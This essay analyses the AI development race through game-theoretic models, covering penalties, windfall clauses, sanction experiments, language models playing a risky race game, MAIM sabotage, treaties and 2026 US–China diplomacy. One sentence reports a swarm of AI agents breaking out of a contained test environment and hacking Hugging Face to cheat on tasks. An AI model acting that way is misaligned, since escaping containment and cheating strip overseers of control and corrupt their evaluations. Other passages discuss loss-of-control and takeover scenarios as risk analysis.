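The preemption threshold equals the planner's when the penalty *M* is twice the loss *D*. With an investment of 10, a 0.8 probability of safe deployment and a loss of 100, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and a penalty of 200 raises it to the planner's 62.5. With five developers, the same reasoning gives a penalty of 5*D*. These figures exclude harm to anyone other than the developers.

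A penalty of 2*D* moves the suicide region, the range in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it, upwards. Tan says that the penalty eliminates the region, but if AGI is worth 70 and the penalty is 200, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would still rather lead. With the penalty, developers deploy only when the two of them gain in total, not counting the penalty, which somebody else receives.

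### Why the money has to come first

Nobody can collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to post the money before they deploy. An independent custodian would hold it in escrow, or a separate legal entity would hold it as part of a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, even if nothing went wrong.

In Tan's equations, by contrast, the developer pays only if its AGI is unsafe, so it must post more for the same deterrence. A penalty of 200 with a 20 percent chance of falling due costs 40 on average, so a certain forfeit of 40 deters uncertified deployment just as well. The certain forfeit also works better on an overconfident developer. A developer that puts its chance of deploying safely at 95 percent expects the penalty of 200 to cost it only 10 on average, but it would lose the 40 whatever it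 believed.

Tan acknowledges that no firm or state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but treats the result as a guide to direction, since any penalty raises the threshold somewhat. The rule could also set a realistic amount for severe but survivable disasters. Making forfeiture certain shrinks the sum, but in this example it is still four times the investment.

A forfeit may also add little to the fear of extinction, because a developer that expects to die if its AGI fails won't miss the money. The forfeit then matters only when the AGI is safe, and it has to be 50 instead of 40. Tan replies that a developer can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, so a penalty aimed at smaller disasters also discourages larger ones. That is reasonable if both kinds of disaster would come from the same flaw in the system. But Tan concedes that a developer that expects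 total dominance may still consider the forfeit worth paying.

### A guaranteed share for second place

Tan's other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share *S* of the prize. This raises the preemption threshold, since every unit the leader hands over also makes following more attractive. Setting it equal to the planner's threshold and solving for *S* gives

*S* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

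With the same numbers, this is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4.

| Loser's share of the prize | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

At a share of 0.4, the thresholds meet and the suicide region disappears, which does not happen with the penalty. A developer then wants to lead only if it expects to gain by leading. A worse disaster requires a larger share, but never more than half. If *D* is 1,000, the required share is 0.49.

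At exactly half, neither developer wants to lead, because the leader alone pays for the investment. Each might then wait for the other even when deployment would benefit both. Tan thinks it is better to err toward delay, because the harm from a catastrophe may be unlimited, unlike the harm from waiting.

Combining the two remedies allows each to be less extreme. A penalty of 100 and a share of 0.2 together also raise the preemption threshold to 62.5. The share is harder to guarantee than the penalty, because developers can post a penalty in advance but can't put AGI profits in escrow before they exist. The loser has to trust a winner that may by then be too powerful to sue. Money may also be poor compensation for a state that fears losing its sovereignty.

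### Would firms sign up to share?

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Each firm in their version also rates how bad it would be to donate to charity, using the same scale as for enmity towards a rival, where 1 means as bad as a disaster.

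If every firm pledges its whole windfall, none of them minds who wins, so all take full precautions, but the winner gives the prize away. The table shows when such a pledge is worthwhile if enmity is 0.5, capabilities range from 0 to 2 and the firms will know each other's capabilities during the race.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster without the clause | 23 percent | 45 percent |
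| Each firm's average payoff without it | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| How bad donating can be before firms prefer no clause | 0.42 | 0.67 |

With five firms, each would sign even if it disliked the donation more than a rival's victory, because the race is so dangerous without the clause. Pledging only half the windfall also helps. If donating is rated 0.3, two firms that each do so lower the risk from 23 to 14 percent and are both better off.

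A firm might prefer not to sign, since it would still benefit from a safer race if the others signed. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins.

The clause can also work when the firms already know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 and rates donating at 0.3. If everyone pledges 49 percent, the leader can choose full safety without losing its lead, and its payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.85. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe would only lose by signing.

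Bova and colleagues conclude that the promise is credible, because firms rarely want to leave the clause once they learn their positions. But this applies only until a firm wins. After that, the winner gets no further safety benefit from the clause, and the donation only costs it money. Getting the winner to pay is therefore harder than getting firms to sign, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

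### Where sanctions suppress useful work

So far we have assumed that racing should be discouraged. Evolutionary game theory can help us work out when that is true. It models a population of players who copy whatever strategies earn the most, rather than assuming that they calculate the best one.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones. An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of losing everything it has gained. That developer alone bears this risk, as it would a penalty.

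Suppose the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, but get there *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. They are therefore better off being safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Copying leads to safety only at a higher risk, because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, this makes the average unsafe winner's prize three times as large. Safety spreads only when

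*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones.

| Risk to an unsafe developer | What developers end up doing | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78 percent | Safe work | Safe work |
| 33 to 78 percent | Unsafe work | Safe work |
| Below 33 percent | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |

Only the middle zone needs regulation. Answering a rival's unsafe work with unsafe work can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't help here because a developer that cuts corners in the first round is already ahead when its rival responds. If the prize is far away and income along the way matters more, safe strategies do much better, and developers may even be more careful than is good for them when the risk is low.

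In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, though this slows the safe developers too. In the middle zone, these sanctions reduce unsafe work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. But when they slow the punisher little and the target a lot, they also suppress fast work in the low-risk zone, where the whole group would gain from it. Rewards that speed up safe developers don't have this side effect, but in the middle zone they usually reduce unsafe work less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows the risk and sanctions when it is clearly high.

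*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes sanctioning only developers that promised to be safe and broke the promise. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this policy with sanctions on all developers. Both policies reduce unsafe work in the middle zone, but sanctioning all developers also holds back useful work when risk is low.

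The low-risk zone is wide enough to include a 30 percent chance of losing everything because the model counts only the developers' own gains. If each disaster also did other people harm worth ten times the prize, unsafe work would be best only at risks below about 3 percent. Over-regulation is therefore a real danger for ordinary AI products but a much smaller one for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

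The models also match frontier AI only loosely, because they typically include a hundred or more developers that imitate each other, while the frontier has only a handful. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that unsafe work is less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could focus on an influential minority. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this whole literature for focusing on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social context.

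### How people respond to a private risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a similar game on 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

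A winner could then lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this was proportional to how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Losers faced no such risk. The table shows the expected points in a nine-round race for players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
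|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the private risk is 10 percent, unsafe development is the dominant strategy, and two players who both develop unsafely still do well. At 60 and 90 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt for these players, and two safe players do far better than two unsafe ones.

The researchers had expected people to be safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A version of their evolutionary model with little random error predicts that unsafe choices would fall from 98 to 2 percent. People's attitudes to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In some situations, an unsafe choice by the opponent roughly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in reply. This finding came from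 an exploratory analysis, not one planned in advance.

The result is a warning to regulators that a penalty can make safety the better choice in theory and still fail if each player expects the other to be unsafe. But companies with lawyers and economists may calculate more carefully than volunteers in a short online game, and a real fine could fall on losers as well as winners. The experiment also kept the rivalry the same throughout, so it doesn't show how people would respond if second place paid more.

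### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game at the same three levels of risk (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table shows how often each model chose unsafe development in the first five rounds, averaged over those levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
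| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| The three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The level of risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models did, while Claude Sonnet 5, like people, responded mostly to its opponent's last move. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but almost all of the two Claude models' games fell into only two of them.

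Races with three to five players showed no general pattern by group size. GPT-5-nano's rate of risk-taking was 33 percent when it was last and 20 percent when it led. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the rate was higher in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent).

The models may have made these choices without understanding the game. In a separate test by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. They didn't report the same test for the other seven models. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for companies when a regulator is deciding how large a fine should be. The results are more relevant to companies that let AI agents make competitive decisions, because the choice of model and prompt wording could change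 how much risk those companies take.

### Caps, licences, delays, mergers and public projects

Other rules act on different parts of the payoffs.

| Rule | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | How much a developer gains by racing | Developers may save on safety work first |
| Licence to deploy | Whether a racer can collect its winnings | The regulator must be able to recognise unsafe work |
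| Minimum delay before deployment | The chance that deployment is safe | Being first is still worth as much |
| Merger | How many rivals there are to beat | It concentrates power, and outside rivals remain |
| Cautious public project | How bad it is to lose | The project must be close to the frontier |

In the two-firm example, a cap on computing power would make mutual pacing an equilibrium if it cut a lone racer's share of the prize from 9 to less than 6.7, with the rest going to its rival. If the cap cut that share to less than 5.8, mutual racing would also stop being an equilibrium. A law requiring the firms to share the prize would have the same effect.

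Refusing a licence works like a fine equal to everything the developer would have won, so the 26 and 67 percent detection rates above apply here too. Unlike a fine, it works even if the developer has no money to pay. The regulator also acts before deployment, though not before the dangers of development itself.

A compulsory delay can be useful even if developers keep racing. Suppose AGI is worth 20, the loss is 100 and a delay raises the chance of safe deployment from 0.8 to 0.9 for both of Tan's developers. The preemption threshold falls slightly, from 12.5 to 11.1, so they are no less eager to be first. But the delay raises the leader's expected payoff from −14 to −2 and the follower's from −20 to −10.

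If the two developers merged, the new company would bear both losses and have nobody to preempt, so it would deploy at the planner's threshold of 62.5, as long as no third developer was close behind. A public project makes losing the race less frightening. If a private developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.8 and the public project's at 0.9, its preemption threshold is 25 instead of 12.5, because the saviour premium now works in reverse. A second private rival that it considered less safe would undo this increase.

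Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and cautious public projects improve welfare only in some market environments.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

The companies calling for a slowdown may want rules that keep new competitors out, since they can afford lawyers and safety testers more easily than small firms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) features some of these companies.

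The objection is much stronger for some rules than for others. A licence that costs every developer 1, whether it races or paces, doesn't affect an established firm's choice between the two. It only excludes newcomers that expect to earn less than 1. A fine on racing, by contrast, applies to incumbents too and costs a careful newcomer nothing. A company that asks for fixed costs is therefore more suspect than one that asks for fines on its own racing. Regulators can also exempt small systems and set fines in proportion to revenue.

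Having fewer competitors may sometimes reduce danger, as it does in several of the models, but that doesn't justify rules that only keep newcomers out. If incumbents still race each other, society pays the higher prices of a concentrated market while much of the risk remains.

### Can rivals agree privately?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or divide a market. If developers tried to avoid regulation by agreeing among themselves to slow down, the agreement could look like a cartel, and so could a promise to share profits with the loser. A windfall clause that sends the profits to charity is easier to defend, although firms would still be agreeing to compete less fiercely.

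Supporters of such agreements can reply that the law allows some exceptions. The European Union can permit an agreement that benefits consumers and restricts competition no more than necessary. A government can also impose the slowdown itself, and American companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that would bind them all. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* mentions joint work on safety tests as an alternative to an arms race. Such work carries less legal risk because it needn't limit anyone's output.

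Firms may also slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each slows down because it expects the other to respond, and courts usually treat parallel behaviour as lawful if the firms didn't arrange it. But firms that can't talk will find it harder to settle on the same equilibrium, so the legal risk of talking is a real obstacle in a stag hunt.

### The penalties in force in 2026

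The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

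For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, the European maximum would be $300 million. In the two-firm example, a fine had to exceed about a fifth of the prize to protect mutual pacing, even with perfect detection. If the prize is a lasting lead in AI, 3 percent of one year's revenue is probably far too little, and $1 million is negligible. Neither law penalises speed itself, so a developer that publishes its plans, manages the risks it identifies and reports its accidents can comply with both while developing as fast as it likes.

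The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could matter more than its fines, because it threatens the developer's sales across the European market. The developer could still sell elsewhere, and neither law can stop a foreign rival that doesn't do business where that law applies.

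## Deterrence between states

A country that slows only its own developers may give the lead to a foreign rival, depending on which game the two sides are playing. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example are in different countries, and one government is certain to fine its own firm 3 for racing, so that firm paces.

If *L* is 10, the foreign firm gets 7.1 by racing and 5 by pacing, so it races. The risk of disaster falls from 15 to 10 percent, but the home firm's payoff falls from 2.75 to −0.1, and few governments would accept that for long. If *L* is 40, the foreign firm gets 4.1 by racing and 5 by pacing, so it slows down too. A domestic law can therefore stop the race in a stag hunt, because it assures the rival that the home firm will hold back, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival still does better by racing.

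When states are the players, as in the RAND game, no government above them can impose a fine. The penalty has to come from the rival, or from a treaty the rivals enforce on each other.

### The threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for a penalty is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The clearest trigger would be an attempt to have AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. Any rival with the means can act without approval from a court or alliance.

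The sabotage could start quietly. Spies find out what the project is doing, and then insiders tamper with the training data or hackers degrade the training, making the model worse than expected. If that fails, the rival can openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes are among the last options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

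They consider the threat credible because sabotage is much easier than building the AI, and because a rival would have a strong motive. If the project succeeds, the rival is at the mercy of whoever controls the AI, and if the developers lose control, everybody is in danger. The motive for nuclear retaliation is weaker, since a country that has already been attacked saves little by destroying the attacker. Sabotage also happens before anyone has won, so it avoids the problem Tan raised about nuclear comparisons, that a beaten follower can't retaliate.

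The first two rows of the table below give Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, which can show how the threat of attack works. Suppose each state attacks any racing project it sees. Each attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A state whose project is ruined gets the payoff it would have had from pacing, minus 1.

| One state's expected payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
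|---|---|---|
| It paces, no sabotage | 3 | 0 |
| It races, no sabotage | 4 | 2 |
| It paces, with sabotage | 3 | 1.9 |
| It races, with sabotage | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Pacing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, attacks must succeed more than 50 percent of the time to make mutual pacing an equilibrium, and more than 59 percent to rule out mutual racing.

The threat is credible here because a state gains more from attacking than it loses. A state that is pacing while its rival races expects to gain 2.4 from an attack, before subtracting what it loses by attacking. If it also expects the rival's AI to cause a disaster in which it would lose 3, the attack is worth 4.8. So the prospect of a shared loss can make a state willing to sabotage a racing rival even when it wouldn't make the state slow down, and the rival then faces a private loss. In Polborn's model, the least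 fearful player sets the risk for everyone, but when sabotage is possible, a fearful state can make a confident one act somewhat more cautiously.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would set it off. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI can take over research gradually, which is harder to recognize. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic, could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would know less.

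Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should spell out the steps of escalation in advance and separate destabilising projects from acceptable ones, using inspections if possible. That would help, but it doesn't settle which projects count as destabilising. The same data centre can train a customer service model one month and an automated researcher the next. Schelling thought a threat might need to come with a promise to spare those who comply, and a state that can't tell what counts as compliance has no such promise.

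A second worry is that a state could hide its project or spread it over many sites. The reply is that frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Building them underground would cost far more and take years longer, and hackers and insiders could still get in. This reply is fairly convincing for training on today's scale. But the threat in the example above leaves little room for missed projects or failed attacks. If a rival notices only 60 percent of secret projects and its attacks work 80 percent of the time, it stops 48 percent of the projects, which is slightly too few to deter. Sabotage also works better against training than against a finished model, which its owner can copy to other sites.

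The most serious objection is probably that an attack could escalate into war. If an attack had a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 40, that risk would add 4 to the attacker's expected losses. A state that fears only losing the race would then let its rival go ahead, since the attack is worth 2.4 to it, while a state that also fears the disaster would still attack, since the attack is worth 4.8 to it. Fear of the disaster therefore makes the threat of attack credible, but it also makes war more likely if deterrence fails.

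Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states have many options short of bombing and can build data centres far from cities to limit harm to civilians. But Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might be more willing to strike first if it thought it could keep the fighting below the nuclear level, and that it could be wrong about this.

### Would a treaty hold?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect states to keep a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. Armed forces want many of the capabilities that such a treaty would ban, and each side would suspect the other of continuing to develop them in secret.

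Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold without such a threat. They start from what advocates of racing believe, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished.
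- An AI that can defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control it.
- Even if the AI stays under control, the few people who direct it could overthrow their own government. An American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

A state that believes this prefers mutual restraint to winning, and races only if it expects its rival to race. In the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman intend, both sides get 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their table swaps the last two, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. This is why they say verification can be far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff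 from mutual restraint. If that were 3 instead of 10, the state would need to be more than 50 percent confident.

People who think the winner takes everything can fairly object that threatening to race if the other side cheats works only if there is still a race to resume. A state that secretly builds superintelligence may end the contest permanently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a defector expects 7, rather than the 7.5 from cooperating, only because the rival responds after the first round. If the rival can never respond, the defector gets 4 in every round and expects 10. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects whoever has superintelligence to have "complete dominance".

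One calculation can include both positions. Suppose inspectors catch some cheats in time, and those cheats get a payoff of 7. Suppose also that some of the cheats who succeed lose control of their AI or start a war, and get 0.

| Chance that a successful cheat ends in ruin | Share of cheats that inspectors must catch in time |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 percent | 75 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent |
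| 25 percent or more | None |

So the dispute is more about how likely the winner is to survive than about whether the winner takes everything. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends most on the likelihood of losing control, but they take no position on it. They do give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. If the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control by building superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, a government that cares only about national survival will build it. A treaty would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

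### Checking compliance

Arms control is rare partly because inspections reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a state must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. Treaties therefore work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy.

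AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would pass them because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can already detect. This argument was more plausible in 2024. Frontier companies now train general-purpose models that they both sell to customers and use for their own research, so inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing as well as the size of the buildings.

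Inspectors could start by checking where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections with devices on the chips that prove their location. The inspections could begin immediately but require access to data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses ways to check what the chips are doing. Both countries could check hardware and code together, and confidential computing could confirm facts about a computation without revealing the rest of it.

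*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People would keep access to current AI. The research ban is probably the hardest part to check, because a new algorithm can exist in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective.

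### The AI Futures Project's plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends, rather than forecasts, a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the scenario's contributors, the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices while other countries behave realistically, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

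Under the deal, the two governments start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones through sales records and power use, and moving them to data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that if one side hid the other 1.5 percent and used it all for a secret military AI, that side would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

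The plan answers the winner-takes-all argument differently from Katzke and Futerman. It tries to make cheating too slow to win, so it doesn't rely on a cheater fearing its own AI. It also sets a time limit, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small hidden project succeed. The two countries would therefore keep developing AI under a cap on capabilities that they raise together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on safety for about ten years.

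Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a danger of the pause. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the countries could race with far more computing power than they had before it. This matters little to someone who thinks extinction is 99 percent likely without a deal, but the plan could seem worse than no deal to someone who puts the chance at 10 percent and expects a shortage of computing power to slow AI down.

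The AI Futures Project proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, so China could stop them if it detected a breach of the agreement. This is sabotage that the target has agreed to, and it removes much of the doubt about whether an attack would work. Withholding a message is also less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre. But the arrangement would give each country power over the other's economy, which it could use in unrelated disputes.

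China might accept the deal, in the project's view, because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Washington would refuse for the same reason. If the deal kept the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections can prove that both sides are obeying the rules, but they can't settle who should be ahead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan lacks procedures for making decisions. Two countries that trusted each other's data could still disagree about when to raise the limit.

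These objections seem right to me as objections to the politics, and they apply to any treaty that freezes or closes a gap.

### How China answered the calls for pacing

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called on AI companies to slow down, which gave Beijing a chance to respond to an American proposal. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

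Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on the Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Guo called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development, and neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in the remarks the state news agency published. Beijing also called Amodei's plan a Cold War script (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

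The reply fits Friedman's prediction, since Amodei had asked for both a slower race and measures to keep China behind. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer without the chip controls.

It is also unclear how much the Chinese government is racing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony given to a committee of the US Congress that April, argues that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to achieve AGI. If so, the American fear that restraint would give China a decisive advantage is exaggerated, at least for now. But Chinese companies may have different goals from their government, and the government could change its mind if it saw AGI coming.

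### What the two governments agreed

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026) calls it a cautious but meaningful step in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip controls out of the talks. Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts,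 which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

Soon afterwards, an official Chinese statement called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump showed less interest in new limits. When asked about regulating advanced AI, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

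In November, before a further summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

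The United States and China had an agreement about advanced AI in late 2026, but the terms they had published before the Shenzhen summit contained no limit on training, no inspections and no penalty. In the models, such an agreement doesn't change the payoffs from racing. It could still affect beliefs, because the danger would become common knowledge if one country reported a near miss. A working channel could also stop a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage, which would matter a great deal if states ever adopted the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But neither country would learn from the agreement that the other had sped up.

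Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for building on what is possible now through "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer while the other does the same. This requires almost no trust, and it would make a race less dangerous even if it didn't slow it. Shared testing methods could also help with a later treaty, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model before they could agree that nobody was building one.

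## What developers and governments did in 2026

In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly called for slower development, while their companies kept releasing more capable AI models. Several of the game-theory models above predict both, so this doesn't by itself show which game the companies are in.

### What the models predict

| Model | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race while admitting the danger, and welcome rules that bind everyone |
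| Stag hunt | Race while they doubt each other, offer to slow down together, and do so once they have enough assurance |
| Tan's race to deploy AGI | Deploy even at an expected loss, and hurry more if each thinks it is the safer developer |
| Fudenberg and Koh's firms at a high hazard | Slow down when ahead, without waiting for an agreement |

Only Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard case predicts that a developer will slow down alone. Offers to slow down together are easy to make and fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the two-firm example with *L* at 10, a racing firm's payoff rises from 2.75 to 7.1 if it persuades its rival to pace. With *L* at 40, it rises from −1.75 to 4.1. A firm that intends to race therefore has a reason to call for restraint in either game. A developer's sacrifices are better evidence than its offers, especially if its rivals give up nothing.

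### From Davos to the employees' statement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would also prefer slower progress, but that an agreement with foreign adversaries would be very hard to enforce. He thought that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and they could work something out.

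The following week, Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he couldn't see how to convince them to stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Quartz took it to mean that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it.

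Quartz reports that by June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had called for a mechanism through which developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause AI development together. The company ruled out doing so alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays its explanation that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Anthropic is one of the companies the argument describes, and its explanation is premise 2 of that argument.

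In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement didn't ask for a pause. Its premise was that no company or country can slow down alone.

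The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total above 1,200, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

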